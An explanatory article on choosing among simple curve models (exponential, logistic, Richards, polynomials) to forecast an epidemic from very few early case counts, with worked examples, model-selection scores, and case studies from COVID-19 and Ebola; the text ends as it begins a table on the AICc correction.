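# Choosing among simple curve models when an epidemic's early data are very limited

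## What is being chosen, and what do early epidemic data look like?

Epidemic forecasting means estimating how many people a disease will affect, and when, from the cases counted so far. One of the simplest methods uses only those counts. The forecaster picks a curve with a short formula, adjusts it to match the counts closely, and extends it beyond the last one. These curves, which epidemiologists call phenomenological growth models, describe the shape of the growth but not who infects whom. Mechanistic models represent transmission itself, for example by dividing a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people and calculating how people move from one group to the next.

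The forecaster is choosing which formula to fit to the data. In the first weeks of an epidemic there may be only five to twenty counts, and a straight line, an exponential and a curve whose growth slows may all pass close to them. The calibration window is the stretch of data the forecaster fits the curve to. The forecast horizon is how far the forecast extends beyond the last data point.

### The report series

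Early counts usually arrive in a series of official reports, each of which gives the forecaster one more date and total. The epidemic of Ebola disease that the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared on 15 May 2026 is typical. It is caused by the Bundibugyo virus, one of several viruses that cause Ebola disease. The DRC's national public health institute issues numbered situation reports, and the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes bulletins that draw on them.

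A single report can give more than one case count. For 27 May, WHO (2026) gave 125 confirmed cases, people with a positive laboratory test, and 906 suspected cases, people whose illness looked like Ebola but had not yet been confirmed or ruled out. Laboratories had analysed 648 of the 774 samples collected. *Early Epidemic Dynamics of the West African 2014 Ebola Outbreak* points out that a running total including suspected cases can fall, because testing rules some people out. The growth curves in common use cannot follow a falling total, so forecasters mostly prefer confirmed cases.

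Series of confirmed cases have gaps too. Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026), a briefing from a project that assembles case records from public sources, plots confirmed cases by date of confirmation but omits the institute's report number 59. That report gave a total of 1,772 confirmed cases for Ituri province, but the figures for the province's health zones summed to 1,706. The curators could not reconcile the two.

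Confirmed cases are also an indirect measure of infections. They lag behind infections because the disease has an incubation period of 2 to 21 days, according to WHO, and a patient must then seek care, give a sample and wait for the result. When laboratories work through a backlog, a jump in one week's confirmations may reflect testing capacity rather than new spread. WHO included this caution with its chart of confirmed cases in May.

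Early case counts also depend on ascertainment, the share of infections that health workers detect and report. If ascertainment stays at one half, the counts are half the number of infections but grow at the same proportional rate. Changes in ascertainment distort that growth rate. For example, if infections hold steady at 500 a week while ascertainment rises from 20 to 40 per cent over four weeks, reported cases double from 100 to 200 a week.

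### Cumulative cases and incidence

Cumulative cases, written C(t), are the running total up to date t. Incidence is the number of new cases in a day or week, which is the difference between successive totals. WHO's situation report for 21 June, *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), gave 240 new confirmed cases in a week for the DRC and a total that had just passed 1,000.

The running total and the weekly count of new cases can give very different impressions of the same epidemic. On 6 October the running total was 8,728, far more alarming than June's. Yet new cases had barely changed over the three preceding weeks, going from 475 to 487 a week, according to WHO's October bulletin, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). When weekly cases are flat, the running total rises in a straight line.

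The arithmetic from here on uses an invented series in which health workers count 20, 31, 45, 72 and 104 new cases in five successive weeks. The running totals are 20, 51, 96, 168 and 272. Running totals look smoother than weekly counts because each one includes all the earlier cases. They also carry errors forward, so if the second week's count is ten too high, every total from then on is ten too high as well. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, object to fitting running totals because the usual fitting methods treat each error as independent of the others, and in a running total they are not. A forecaster can still write the curve as a formula for the running total, C(t), and can avoid this problem by comparing the curve's change over each week, C(t) − C(t−1), with that week's new cases.

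### Growth rate and doubling time

The growth rate r is the proportional increase per unit of time. Between two dates it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the counts, divided by the time between them. The DRC had 125 confirmed cases on 27 May, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (June 2026) reports 515 on 6 June. The ratio is 4.12 and its logarithm is 1.416, so over ten days r = 0.142 per day, or about 15 per cent more cases each day. The doubling time is ln 2 / r = 0.693 / 0.142, or 4.9 days. These figures describe growth in the reported total, which includes the backlog, so the virus itself may have spread more slowly.

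Exponential growth has a constant rate r, and therefore a constant doubling time. On a plot of the logarithm of the counts against time, it appears as a straight line with slope r, and growth slower than exponential bends downward.

Running totals can show that bend even when new cases grow at a constant rate. In the invented series, weekly new cases grow at about 0.41 per week throughout, but the running total grows at 0.94 per week between the first two reports and at 0.48 between the last two. This happens because the count began at 20 and left out everyone who fell ill earlier. If the epidemic grew at the same pace before the first report, about 39 earlier cases are missing from every total. Confirmed totals for a newly discovered outbreak routinely have this defect because testing starts late.

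### The candidate curves

The table gives each curve first as a rule for how fast total cases grow (dC/dt, the new cases per unit of time) and then as a formula for the total. Parameters are the numbers in the formula that the forecaster estimates from the data. The starting value C(0) is treated as known, so it is not included in the parameter counts here.

| Curve | Growth rule, dC/dt | Cumulative cases, C(t) | Parameters | Reduces to a simpler curve when |
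|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | s | C(0) + st | 1 (s) | – |
| Quadratic | s + 2qt | C(0) + st + qt² | 2 (s, q) | q = 0: straight line |
| Exponential | rC | C(0) e^(rt) | 1 (r) | – |
| Generalized growth | rC^p | [r(1−p)t + C(0)^(1−p)]^(1/(1−p)) | 2 (r, p) | p = 0: straight line; p = 1: exponential |
| Logistic | rC(1 − C/K) | K / [1 + (K/C(0) − 1) e^(−rt)] | 2 (r, K) | K very large: exponential |
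| Gompertz | rC e^(−bt) | C(0) exp[(r/b)(1 − e^(−bt))] | 2 (r, b) | b = 0: exponential |
| Generalized logistic | rC^p (1 − C/K) | no simple formula; a computer solves it step by step | 3 (r, p, K) | p = 1: logistic; K very large: generalized growth |
| Richards | rC[1 − (C/K)^a] | K / [1 + ((K/C(0))^a − 1) e^(−art)]^(1/a) | 3 (r, a, K) | a = 1: logistic; a near 0, with ar held fixed: Gompertz; K very large: exponential |

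A straight line adds the same number of cases every week. An exponential adds cases in proportion to the cases already there, as happens when each patient infects, on average, the same number of others. The quadratic is the simplest curved polynomial, and a forecaster can add higher powers of t, each with one more parameter. Polynomials are not based on how epidemics spread, however. A quadratic with a negative t² coefficient, q, eventually turns down, which a running total of cases cannot do.

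The generalized growth model covers the range between the line and the exponential with one extra parameter, p. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, call p the "deceleration of growth" parameter and describe the curves it produces. At p = 0 incidence is constant. At p = 0.5 incidence rises along a straight line, so the running total, C, is a quadratic. The incidence curve steepens as it climbs if p is above 0.5 and flattens if p is below 0.5. The parameter r is the proportional growth rate only at p = 1. For smaller p that rate is rC^(p−1), which shrinks as the total grows. With p = 0.5, it halves each time the total quadruples, so the doubling time lengthens.

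None of the curves so far has an upper limit, though a polynomial may turn down. The saturating curves level off at a final size K, which the forecaster interprets as the epidemic's eventual total. In the logistic curve, the factor (1 − C/K) slows growth, with little effect at first, and stops it when C reaches K. In the Gompertz curve, the growth rate depends on time and decays exponentially at rate b, so the other parameters determine the final size, K = C(0) e^(r/b).

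These curves differ mainly in their turning point, or inflection, where the running total stops steepening and incidence peaks. A logistic turns at exactly half its final size, K, while a Gompertz turns earlier, at about 37 per cent, as *Simulations in statistical physics and biology* notes. Fixing this fraction is a strong assumption, because a forecaster who fits a logistic in effect assumes that the epidemic will be as large after the peak as before it. Richards proposed his curve in 1959 as a general form of several older ones, according to *Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of COVID-19 outbreak severity* (2020). Its parameter a moves the turning point to a fraction (1 + a)^(−1/a) of K, which is 44 per cent when a = 0.5 and 58 per cent when a = 2.

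Many of these curves are special cases of others. The more general curve can always fit the same counts at least as closely as its special case, on the same measure of fit, even when the simpler curve is the true one.

Authors count parameters differently, which matters when there are only five data points. In *GrowthPredict*, a toolbox for fitting these models, Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2024) fix the starting value C(0) at the first observation, so they count two parameters for the Gompertz curve and three for the Richards curve, as in the table. In *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, Ma (2020) estimates the starting value, and so counts three for the logistic curve and four for the Richards curve. Estimating it is often better, since the first observation is as noisy as any other.

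### Fitting a curve

Fitting a curve means finding the parameter values that bring it closest to the data. A residual is the gap between an observed count and the curve's value on the same date. Least squares, the oldest method, finds the parameter values that minimize the sum of the squared residuals.

A quick way to fit an exponential is to take the logarithms of the case counts and fit a straight line to them. The logarithms of 20, 31, 45, 72 and 104 are 3.00, 3.43, 3.81, 4.28 and 4.64, and the best line through them has a slope of 0.414 per week, which gives a doubling time of 1.7 weeks. The fitted exponential passes through 20.2, 30.5, 46.1, 69.8 and 105.6, leaving residuals of about −0.2, 0.5, −1.1, 2.2 and −1.6 cases.

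Fitting the exponential directly to the counts gives a slightly different answer from fitting a line to their logarithms, because the two methods weigh errors differently. The log fit gives a miss of 10 per cent the same weight at any count. The direct fit gives a miss of ten cases the same weight whether the count is 20 or 1,000, so the large, late counts have the most influence on the result.

The forecaster must also estimate the scatter around the curve. In the example, the counts differ from the fitted line by about 2.7 per cent, a figure estimated from the same five points. Statisticians call its square the noise variance. A linear regression has one free parameter for each regressor plus one for the noise variance, according to StatProofBook, an online collection of statistical proofs. An exponential with an estimated starting value thus has three parameters to estimate, and a Richards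 curve has five.

Maximum likelihood is the other common way to fit a curve. The forecaster assumes a distribution for the scatter and calculates how probable the observed counts would be if a given curve were right. The simplest choice for counts is the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the curve predicts 30.5 cases in the second week, the Poisson probability of exactly 31 is about 7 per cent; if it predicts 45, the probability is 0.6 per cent. The forecaster multiplies these probabilities over all the weeks and keeps the parameter values that give the largest product. If the errors are normally distributed with constant variance, maximum likelihood and least squares choose the same curve.

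Real counts usually scatter more widely than the Poisson distribution allows, which epidemiologists call overdispersion. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with an additional parameter, α, which is one more quantity to estimate. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the variance is (1 + α) times the mean. With α = 5, the count in a week with 100 expected cases typically differs from 100 by about 24, compared with 10 under the Poisson.

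Ma separates two sources of scatter. Observation error comes from counting, for example when patients never see a doctor or a clerk mistypes a number. Process error comes from the epidemic itself, since whom each patient infects depends on chance. This error carries forward because if chance produces more patients one week, they go on to infect others.

### Time points, not patients

When a curve is fitted to an epidemic's case counts, each report supplies one data point, however many patients it covers. More patients do make each count steadier, as Poisson scatter is about 10 per cent of an expected count of 100 and 3 per cent of a count of 1,000. But they do not reduce the percentage error from a backlog that inflates one week's count by a fifth, and the shape of the curve still has to come from the differences between dates. A polynomial with five coefficients can pass exactly through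 any five counts, whether they total 300 cases or 300,000, which leaves no residuals from which to judge the noise. This is the extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the noise as if it were signal. Scores such as AIC, AICc and BIC, which combine a measure of fit with a penalty for each parameter, are designed to discourage overfitting.

Using daily instead of weekly counts helps less than the number of data points suggests. Five weeks of data give 35 daily counts instead of five weekly ones, but they cover the same period, and the daily counts are smaller and noisier. A slowdown that takes two months to show will not appear in either set of counts.

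### What the forecaster has to answer

"How will the epidemic develop?" can be a question about next week's new cases, the total three months from now, the date of the peak, or the final size. King and colleagues list the timing and height of the peak and the total size among the main unknowns early in an outbreak.

Straight-line, exponential and generalized growth curves rise forever, so they can estimate the count at a given date but not a peak or final size. A saturating curve always gives a peak and a final size, K, even when the data show no slowing. Whether counts from before the peak can narrow K to a useful range is a question of practical identifiability. The date of the peak is not very sensitive to K. For a logistic curve, the peak comes ln(K/C(0) − 1)/r after the start, so with C(0) = 125 and r = 0.142 per day, it falls on day 31 if K is 10,000 cases and on day 36 if K is 20,000.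 Doubling K delays the peak by about as long as cases take to double early in the epidemic.

The forecast horizon matters as much as the choice of curve. Extending the exponential from the worked example gives about 160 new cases next week and a running total of roughly 45,000 after twelve more weeks. If every week instead repeats the latest week's 104 cases, the running total grows in a straight line and reaches 1,520 after twelve weeks. The exponential forecast is about one and a half times the straight-line forecast for next week's new cases, and about thirty times for the twelve-week total.

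## Why can the curve that fits best forecast worst?

A forecaster measures a curve's fit against the counts already collected, but the forecast's accuracy depends on later counts. When there are few data points, the curve that fits the existing counts best can forecast the later ones worst. An invented series of 20, 31, 45, 72 and 104 new cases in five successive weeks shows how.

### A perfect fit to five counts

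We can fit polynomials of rising degree to the logarithms of the five counts. The straight line is the exponential again. The quadratic adds a squared term, and each higher degree adds one more term, up to the quartic, which has five coefficients for five points. Each polynomial gives a forecast for week eight, three weeks after the last count.

| Polynomial for the log counts | Coefficients | Typical miss on the five counts | Estimated noise | Forecast of new cases in week 8 |
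|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line (exponential growth) | 2 | 2.1% | 2.7% | 366 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 340 |
| Cubic | 4 | 1.9% | 4.3% | 245 |
| Quartic | 5 | 0 | no estimate possible | 0.1 |

Each added coefficient improves the fit, and the quartic passes exactly through all five counts. But it forecasts 0.1 cases for week eight, even though the epidemic has been growing by half every week.

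On the log scale, the quartic's forecast three weeks ahead is a weighted sum of the five log counts, with weights of 15, −70, 126, −105 and 35. These weights are so large that a small error in one count becomes a large error in the forecast. If health workers had counted 46 cases in the third week instead of 45, the quartic's forecast would be sixteen times as high, at 1.6 cases. The same extra case would raise the exponential's forecast only from 366 to 367.

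A forecaster estimates the noise by dividing the sum of the squared residuals by the degrees of freedom, which is the number of points minus the number of coefficients. The line leaves three degrees of freedom and the quartic leaves none, so the quartic's noise estimate is zero divided by zero. The quadratic and the cubic fit the counts slightly better than the line, but their noise estimates are larger because each added coefficient uses up a degree of freedom and reduces the sum of the squared residuals only a little.

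### Bias and variance

Suppose the same epidemic could run many times, with the same underlying growth but fresh noise in the counts, and a forecaster fitted the same type of curve each time. Bias is the gap between the average of those forecasts and the true value. Variance measures how much the forecasts differ from one run to the next. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the standard formula for a forecast's expected squared error:

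expected squared error = variance of the new observation + bias² + variance of the forecast

Part of the forecast error is noise in the future count itself, which no curve can remove. An exponential is biased when growth is slowing, because its growth rate is constant whatever value of r the forecaster chooses. A quartic has little bias, since it can bend to almost any shape, but its variance is very high. Adding a parameter usually lowers bias and raises variance, and the curve overfits when the added variance is larger than the reduction in squared bias.

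For this reason, as Shmueli stresses, explaining well and predicting well can require different models. Someone testing a theory of how epidemics slow down wants the least biased curve, while a forecaster wants the smallest total error and may get it from a curve known to be wrong.

### Five points, a line and a quadratic

We can calculate the variance exactly for the line and the quadratic. Suppose the log of each weekly count scatters around the true curve with standard deviation σ. If the five weeks are numbered x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, a forecast three weeks after the last count is for x = 5.

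The line's forecast is the average of the five log counts plus five times the estimated slope. Its variance has three parts:

- The new count brings its own noise, σ².
- The average of five counts has variance σ²/5, or 0.2σ².
- The slope has variance σ²/10, because the squares of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 add up to 10. The forecast multiplies the slope by 5 and therefore its variance by 25, which gives 2.5σ².

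The total for the straight line is 3.7σ². The quadratic adds a term c(x² − 2), where c measures the curvature. Subtracting 2, the average of x² over the five weeks, keeps this term separate from the line, so the earlier parts do not change. Over the five weeks, x² − 2 takes the values 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, whose squares add up to 14, so the estimate of c has variance σ²/14. At x = 5 the term is 23c, which adds 23²σ²/14, or about 37.8σ², for a total of about 41.5σ².

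A 95 per cent prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future count with that probability. Suppose the forecaster estimates σ at 0.2, which is roughly the Poisson scatter of a week with 25 cases. The standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.2 × √3.7 = 0.385 for the line and 0.2 × √41.5 = 1.288 for the quadratic. The interval's half-width is this standard deviation times a multiplier. Because σ is estimated from only a few residuals, the multiplier comes from the t distribution, which gives wider intervals when there are fewer degrees of freedom. It is 3.18 for the line, with three degrees of freedom, and 4.30 for the quadratic, with two. The half-widths are 1.22 and 5.54 on the log scale. In counts, the line's interval runs from the forecast divided by 3.4 to the forecast multiplied by 3.4, while the quadratic's factor is about 255.

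Applied to the forecasts in the table, these factors give intervals of 107 to 1,244 cases for the exponential and 1 to about 87,000 for the quadratic. If the forecaster knew σ instead of having to estimate it, the multiplier would be 1.96 for both curves, and the factors would shrink to 2.1 for the exponential and 12.5 for the quadratic. Much of the width of the quadratic's interval therefore comes from estimating the noise with only two degrees of freedom.

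Shorter horizons are kinder to both curves, and the gap between them is smaller:

| Weeks ahead | Variance, line | Variance, quadratic | 95% interval, line | 95% interval, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1σ² | 5.6σ² | factor of 2.5 | factor of 7.7 |
| 2 | 2.8σ² | 16.8σ² | factor of 2.9 | factor of 34 |
| 3 | 3.7σ² | 41.5σ² | factor of 3.4 | factor of 255 |

### How fast must growth be slowing?

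The comparison so far includes only variance. If the epidemic is slowing, the exponential is also biased, and at some point the quadratic becomes the better choice.

Suppose the true log count follows a line plus c(x² − 2), with c negative. The fitted line leaves the curved term out, so three weeks ahead its forecast is off by 23c on average, and its squared bias is 529c². The quadratic has no bias here, but estimating c adds 529σ²/14 to its variance. The quadratic therefore has the smaller expected squared error when

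529c² > 529σ²/14, or |c| > σ/√14.

The right-hand side is the standard error of the estimate of c, meaning the typical size of its error. A different horizon would replace 23 with another number, which would also appear on both sides and cancel. The break-even point is therefore the same for forecasts one week and ten weeks ahead, although the loss of accuracy from choosing the wrong model grows quickly with the horizon.

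Wu, Harris and McAuley proved a general version of this rule for linear models in 2007, and Shmueli restates it. Dropping terms improves prediction when the number of dropped terms times σ² exceeds the sum of squares of the part of the true curve that the remaining terms cannot reproduce. In the example that sum is 14c², which gives the same rule. Leaving out a real effect is more likely to help when the data are noisy, the effect is small, or the sample is small, all of which are common in the first weeks of an epidemic.

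The threshold is high for an epidemic. With σ = 0.2, |c| must exceed 0.053. The growth rate is the slope of the log curve, which changes by 2c each week, so the growth rate must fall by more than 0.107 every week. In the invented series, it averages 0.41 per week. A slowdown at the threshold would take it from 0.63 at the first count to 0.20 at the last, lengthening the doubling time from 1.1 to 3.5 weeks. If the slowdown continued, new cases would peak less than two weeks after the last report.

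A slowdown milder than the threshold can still be serious. If the growth rate halved over the five reports, from 0.55 to 0.28 per week, the exponential would overshoot by an average factor of about 2.2 three weeks ahead. Yet its expected squared error on the log scale would be 0.78, against 1.66 for the quadratic, even though the quadratic has exactly the right shape. Both forecasts are poor at the threshold, where the exponential overshoots by an average factor of 3.4 and the quadratic's total error is just as large.

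With cleaner data, the quadratic forecasts better at a smaller slowdown in growth. At the 2.7 per cent noise of the invented series, growth would need to be falling by only 0.014 per week each week. Real counts of this size are noisier than that, because Poisson scatter alone is 22 per cent for a week with 20 cases and 10 per cent for a week with 104.

The rule is hard to apply because it depends on the true curvature, and the forecaster has only an estimate whose typical error is as large as the threshold. Penalised scores such as AIC base the choice on that same estimate.

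### The polynomial forecasts of spring 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several people published polynomial curves fitted to case or death counts. The best known is the "cubic model" by Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, which the White House Council of Economic Advisers posted on Twitter on 5 May 2020. According to Business Insider's *White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett created a baffling 'cubic model'* (2020), its curve of US deaths peaked in mid-April and implied no deaths by 15 May. More than 2,000 Americans died of the virus on the day the chart appeared. The death toll passed 70,000 that week and, according to a press summary by KFF Health News, was close to 100,000 by 24 May.

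Hassett said the chart was never a forecast. He told the *New York Times*, in an interview quoted by Business Insider, that it was "just a canned function in Excel, a cubic polynomial", meant to smooth out daily swings and to illustrate a University of Washington forecast. He also said that neither the president nor the coronavirus task force had seen it. Larry Kudlow, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House changed nothing because of it. But the *Washington Post*, as quoted in The Week's *Trump's rosy COVID-19 predictions were reportedly fed by faulty White House economic modeling*, reported that Hassett's modelling had proved "too good to be true" by the end of April and that the president stayed on course regardless.

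Isaac Ben-Israel, a Tel Aviv University professor who chaired Israel's space agency, wrote in *The end of exponential growth* (2020) on 16 April that Israel's epidemic had peaked two weeks earlier and would probably fade within two more weeks. He argued that the epidemic followed this pattern in all countries, whether or not they had locked down, and recommended that Israel's full workforce return within weeks. His supporting material included a polynomial of degree 6, according to Fund's *Predicting the course of COVID with a “cubic model”*, a set of university course notes on these forecasts.

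For two weeks the forecast looked good. Last's *The First Wave of COVID-19 in Israel* records that new cases fell from a peak of 1,131 a day to slightly more than 100 on 30 April. Israel365 News' *Israeli Mathematician Accurately Predicted 40-Day Covid-19 Peak* called Ben-Israel "precisely correct" and reported a new claim that the expected second wave would not come. But cases began to rise again in late May and reached nearly 2,000 a day around 22 July, according to Last.

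Both countries had weeks of daily counts, so neither failure came from a shortage of data points. Polynomials extrapolate badly even with that much data, because the highest power dominates as x grows and the curve eventually heads steeply up or down whatever the epidemic does. Israel's epidemic had lasted 56 days by 16 April. If a forecaster fits a degree-6 polynomial to 56 daily counts and extends it 14 days ahead, the forecast error is roughly 40 times the scatter of a single day's count. For a straight line, it is about 1.1 times.

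Ben-Israel also relied on each day's new cases as a percentage of the running total, which falls in almost any epidemic. In the countries the article covers, the percentage fell from about 30 to below 5 in seven weeks. But it falls even when new cases hold steady, because the total keeps growing. Israel had 12,758 cases on 16 April, and its new cases had peaked at about 700 a day by the article's count. Another two weeks at a constant 700 a day would have lowered the percentage from 5.5 to 3.1.

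Fund adds an example from India, where the television channel Times Now published a quadratic with a claimed forecasting accuracy of over 94 per cent and a cubic with over 98 per cent. The forecasts were very wrong. If the percentages measured how well the curves fit the existing data, the cubic would be expected to score higher, because the quadratic is a special case of it.

### More data lower the price of a parameter

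The case against extra parameters weakens as the series lengthens. For n equally spaced points, the number 14 in the break-even rule becomes n(n² − 1)(n² − 4)/180, which is 528 for ten points and 17,556 for twenty. With σ still at 0.2, the quadratic is the better choice only if growth is falling by more than 0.107 per week each week with five weekly counts, 0.017 with ten and 0.003 with twenty. Ten weeks of counts are enough to justify the quadratic when the doubling time has lengthened from 1.4 to 2.1 weeks, whereas five counts would justify it only if growth were slowing much faster.

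The simple curve's bias grows as the calibration window lengthens, because a longer window takes in more of the epidemic's slowdown. In Ma's simulated epidemic, the exponential curve's estimate of the initial growth rate fell quickly as the window grew, while the logistic and Richards curves gave stable estimates for windows reaching up to the peak.

### The 2015 Ebola forecasting challenge

In a real epidemic, nobody knows the true case counts, so it is hard to tell whether a poor forecast is due to the curve or the data. The RAPIDD Ebola forecasting challenge, which a programme at the US National Institutes of Health ran in late 2015, avoided this problem by using simulated outbreaks. The organisers generated four with a detailed model of Liberia's households, hospitals and burials, then added reporting errors. At five dates in each outbreak, they released the data so far, and eight teams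 forecast new cases one to four weeks ahead.

Viboud, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge*, found no relationship between a model's complexity and its accuracy. They report that two of the three most accurate models had only two parameters, as did the least accurate, the logistic curve. Their own list of the models, however, gives two, six and seven parameters to the three they rank highest. On either count, the number of parameters did not predict accuracy. The teams with the two best models used a short calibration window, fitting only a recent stretch of the outbreak, whereas the logistic team fitted its curve from the first week. The challenge therefore cannot separate the effect of the curve from the effect of the window.

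Simpler models appeared to beat more complex ones in a similar contest on real data, the chikungunya challenge that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in 2014 and 2015, with 38 participants in the final evaluation. This is only mild evidence for simplicity, and *Summary results of the 2014-2015 DARPA Chikungunya challenge* describes the analysis behind it as cursory.

No team could have avoided all the error in the Ebola challenge. People who did not know what noise the organisers had added refitted the simulation model that had generated the data, and its short-term forecasts still missed by 24 per cent on average. The median team missed by 40 per cent, and a basic statistical benchmark, which forecasts each week from the previous three, missed by 57 per cent.

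Flexible curves can fit noise as if it were a real change in the epidemic, as happened in the fourth outbreak. Cases kept climbing in this uncontrolled epidemic, but the added reporting errors produced a dip in the data around the fourth forecast date. Most models fitted the dip as a decline in transmission and forecast a peak that never came. Even the refitted simulation model failed to forecast the continued rise.

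### Logistic against generalized Richards

The logistic curve forecast poorly because it had too few parameters. In the challenge it consistently underestimated the final size, the date of the peak and the number of cases at the peak, with average errors of 49, 36 and 40 per cent respectively (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2018, *Using phenomenological models for forecasting the 2015 Ebola challenge*). Such consistent underestimation indicates bias. The logistic forecasts also had some of the narrowest uncertainty ranges in the challenge, averaging about 10 per cent of the forecast value.

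After the challenge the same group tried the generalized Richards model, which adds both the deceleration parameter p and the Richards parameter a to the logistic. Its early growth can be slower than exponential, and its incidence need not peak at half the final size. The typical error of its incidence forecasts, averaged over all outbreaks and dates, was 60.80 cases, 22 per cent lower than the logistic's 78.00. As more data came in, its final-size estimates were more accurate than the logistic's, which remained too low however much data the group used. Longer series reduce variance but not this kind of bias. The comparison benefits from hindsight, because the group chose the richer curve after seeing how the logistic had failed.

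### Logistic, Richards and sub-epidemic curves on real outbreaks

Adding parameters also helped on real outbreaks, though less evenly. In *A novel sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic waves*, Chowell, Tariq and Hyman (2019) built a curve from overlapping smaller epidemics, as when a disease moves from one town to the next. Each sub-epidemic follows a generalized logistic curve, and a new one starts when total cases in the previous one pass a threshold. The size of successive sub-epidemics can shrink at a constant rate. The full curve has five parameters, compared with three for the Richards curve and two for the logistic.

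The paper compares the three curves on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore, the 2017 plague epidemic in Madagascar and the 2018–19 Ebola epidemic in the DRC. For each outbreak, it fits the curves to the data up to a given date, forecasts ahead, then moves the date forward and repeats. The first Ebola forecast used eight weekly counts and the last used 26. The paper also calls the plague counts weekly, but it lists 50 of them between September and November 2017, so they may be daily. The table below therefore calls the unit a step.

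Coverage is the share of later counts that fell inside the 95 per cent prediction interval, so it should be close to 95 per cent. Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, measured in number of cases. Mean squared error gives large misses more weight.

| Outbreak and horizon | Measure | Sub-epidemic (5 parameters) | Richards (3) | Logistic (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, 2 weeks | Mean absolute error | 9.3 | 11.0 | 21.3 |
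| | Coverage | 86% | 64% | 14% |
| Ebola, 5 weeks | Mean absolute error | 14.1 | 17.0 | 28.1 |
| | Coverage | 69% | 43% | 6% |
| Plague, 5 steps | Mean absolute error | 16.3 | 17.5 | 32.3 |
| | Mean squared error | 878.5 | 624.6 | 1,197.0 |
| | Coverage | 86% | 66% | 10% |
| SARS, 10 days | Mean absolute error | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| | Mean squared error | 83.5 | 79.3 | 81.7 |
| | Coverage | 74% | 59% | 68% |

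For Ebola in the DRC, the sub-epidemic curve, which has more parameters than the logistic, forecast better at every horizon and by every measure. Local outbreaks were following one another, and a single symmetric wave described that pattern poorly. The logistic's five-week prediction intervals contained the true count about one time in eighteen. However, the sub-epidemic curve also missed a late surge in cases.

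The plague results are more mixed. The sub-epidemic curve fit the whole epidemic better than the Richards curve, with a mean squared error of 50.8 against 77.7, but it did worse in forecasts five steps ahead, with 878.5 against 624.6. Its forecasts still missed by slightly less on average, so the higher squared error must come from occasional very large misses, a sign of high variance. For SARS, the three curves had almost the same forecast error, and the extra parameters mainly improved the intervals.

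No curve's intervals reached 95 per cent coverage on any outbreak. They did not account for overdispersion or for the possibility that the curve had the wrong shape.

A forecaster can also assume a slowdown instead of estimating it from a few case counts. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* compared models that calculate new cases from recent ones, using epidemic data from London, New York, San Francisco, Madrid and Barcelona. Before the peak, models with no built-in slowdown, or only a gradual one, overpredicted in all five cities. A model with weakening transmission built in gave the best forecasts in every city when scored on case numbers, and in four of the five when scored on their logarithms.

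## Can AIC, AICc, BIC or cross-validation pick a curve from five to ten points?

A forecaster can try to guard against overfitting by choosing the curve with the lowest penalised score (AIC, AICc or BIC). Cross-validation sets some counts aside, fits the curves to the rest and compares how well each curve predicts the counts set aside. Both approaches work well with hundreds of observations. With five to ten, the penalised scores can depend more on the length of the series than on the counts in it, and how well a curve predicts one or two counts depends mostly on chance.

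### What the three scores estimate

All three scores start from L, the largest likelihood a curve can reach, which is the probability of the observed counts under the best-fitting version of that curve. With n data points and k estimated parameters:

- AIC = 2k − 2 ln L
- AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)
- BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

The parameter count k includes the noise variance (Hyndman, 2023, *AIC calculations*), so an exponential with an estimated starting value has k = 3 and a logistic has k = 4. If the noise is normal with constant variance, −2 ln L equals n ln(RSS/n) plus a constant, where RSS is the sum of squared residuals.

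AIC, which Hirotugu Akaike introduced in 1974, estimates how badly the fitted curve would describe a fresh set of counts from the same epidemic in the same weeks. Suppose a forecaster knows the noise variance σ² and fits a line, which has two coefficients, to five log counts. On average, the squared residuals add up to 3σ², but the squared errors on five fresh log counts would add up to 7σ². Each coefficient adds 2σ² to the gap, one σ² because it fits some of the old noise and another because that fit is wrong for the new noise. Dividing by σ² gives the 2 in AIC's penalty of 2k.

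The forecaster must estimate σ² from the same residuals, and with few points the estimate is often far too small. Dividing the errors on new counts by that estimate then makes them look much too large. For a curve with p coefficients, the true variance divided by its maximum-likelihood estimate averages n/(n − p − 2). Using that ratio changes the penalty from 2k to 2kn/(n − k − 1), the form of AICc given in the course notes *Model Evidence*. Hurvich and Tsai (1989) derived the correction for regressions and for autoregressive models, which predict each value from earlier ones. They recommend it for small samples and for any sample where the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction of the number of data points.

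The AICc correction is therefore meant for fits that estimate the noise level from the data. When the error bars are known, plain AIC is the right statistic, according to *Information criteria and normal regression* (2013), which lists astrophysics papers that used AICc wrongly. A Poisson fit to case counts raises a similar problem because its variance equals its mean, which leaves no separate noise parameter to estimate. The GrowthPredict toolbox of Chowell and colleagues nevertheless applies the AICc formula to Poisson and negative binomial fits.

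BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, estimates how probable each curve is given the data, using an approximation that holds for large n. If one of the candidates generated the data, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as n grows. AIC lacks this property because it is designed for prediction. These facts help little in the first weeks of an epidemic, when n is tiny and none of the candidates is exactly true.

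With seven or fewer data points, BIC penalizes extra parameters less than AIC does, despite its reputation as the stricter score. BIC's penalty per parameter is ln n, which exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 only when n is above e², or about 7.4. The BIC penalty is 1.61 with five points and 1.95 with seven, so a forecaster who uses BIC for caution in week five will select the more complex curve more often than with AIC.

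### The AICc correction at five to twenty points

The second term of AICc depends only on k and n, so we can tabulate it before seeing any data.

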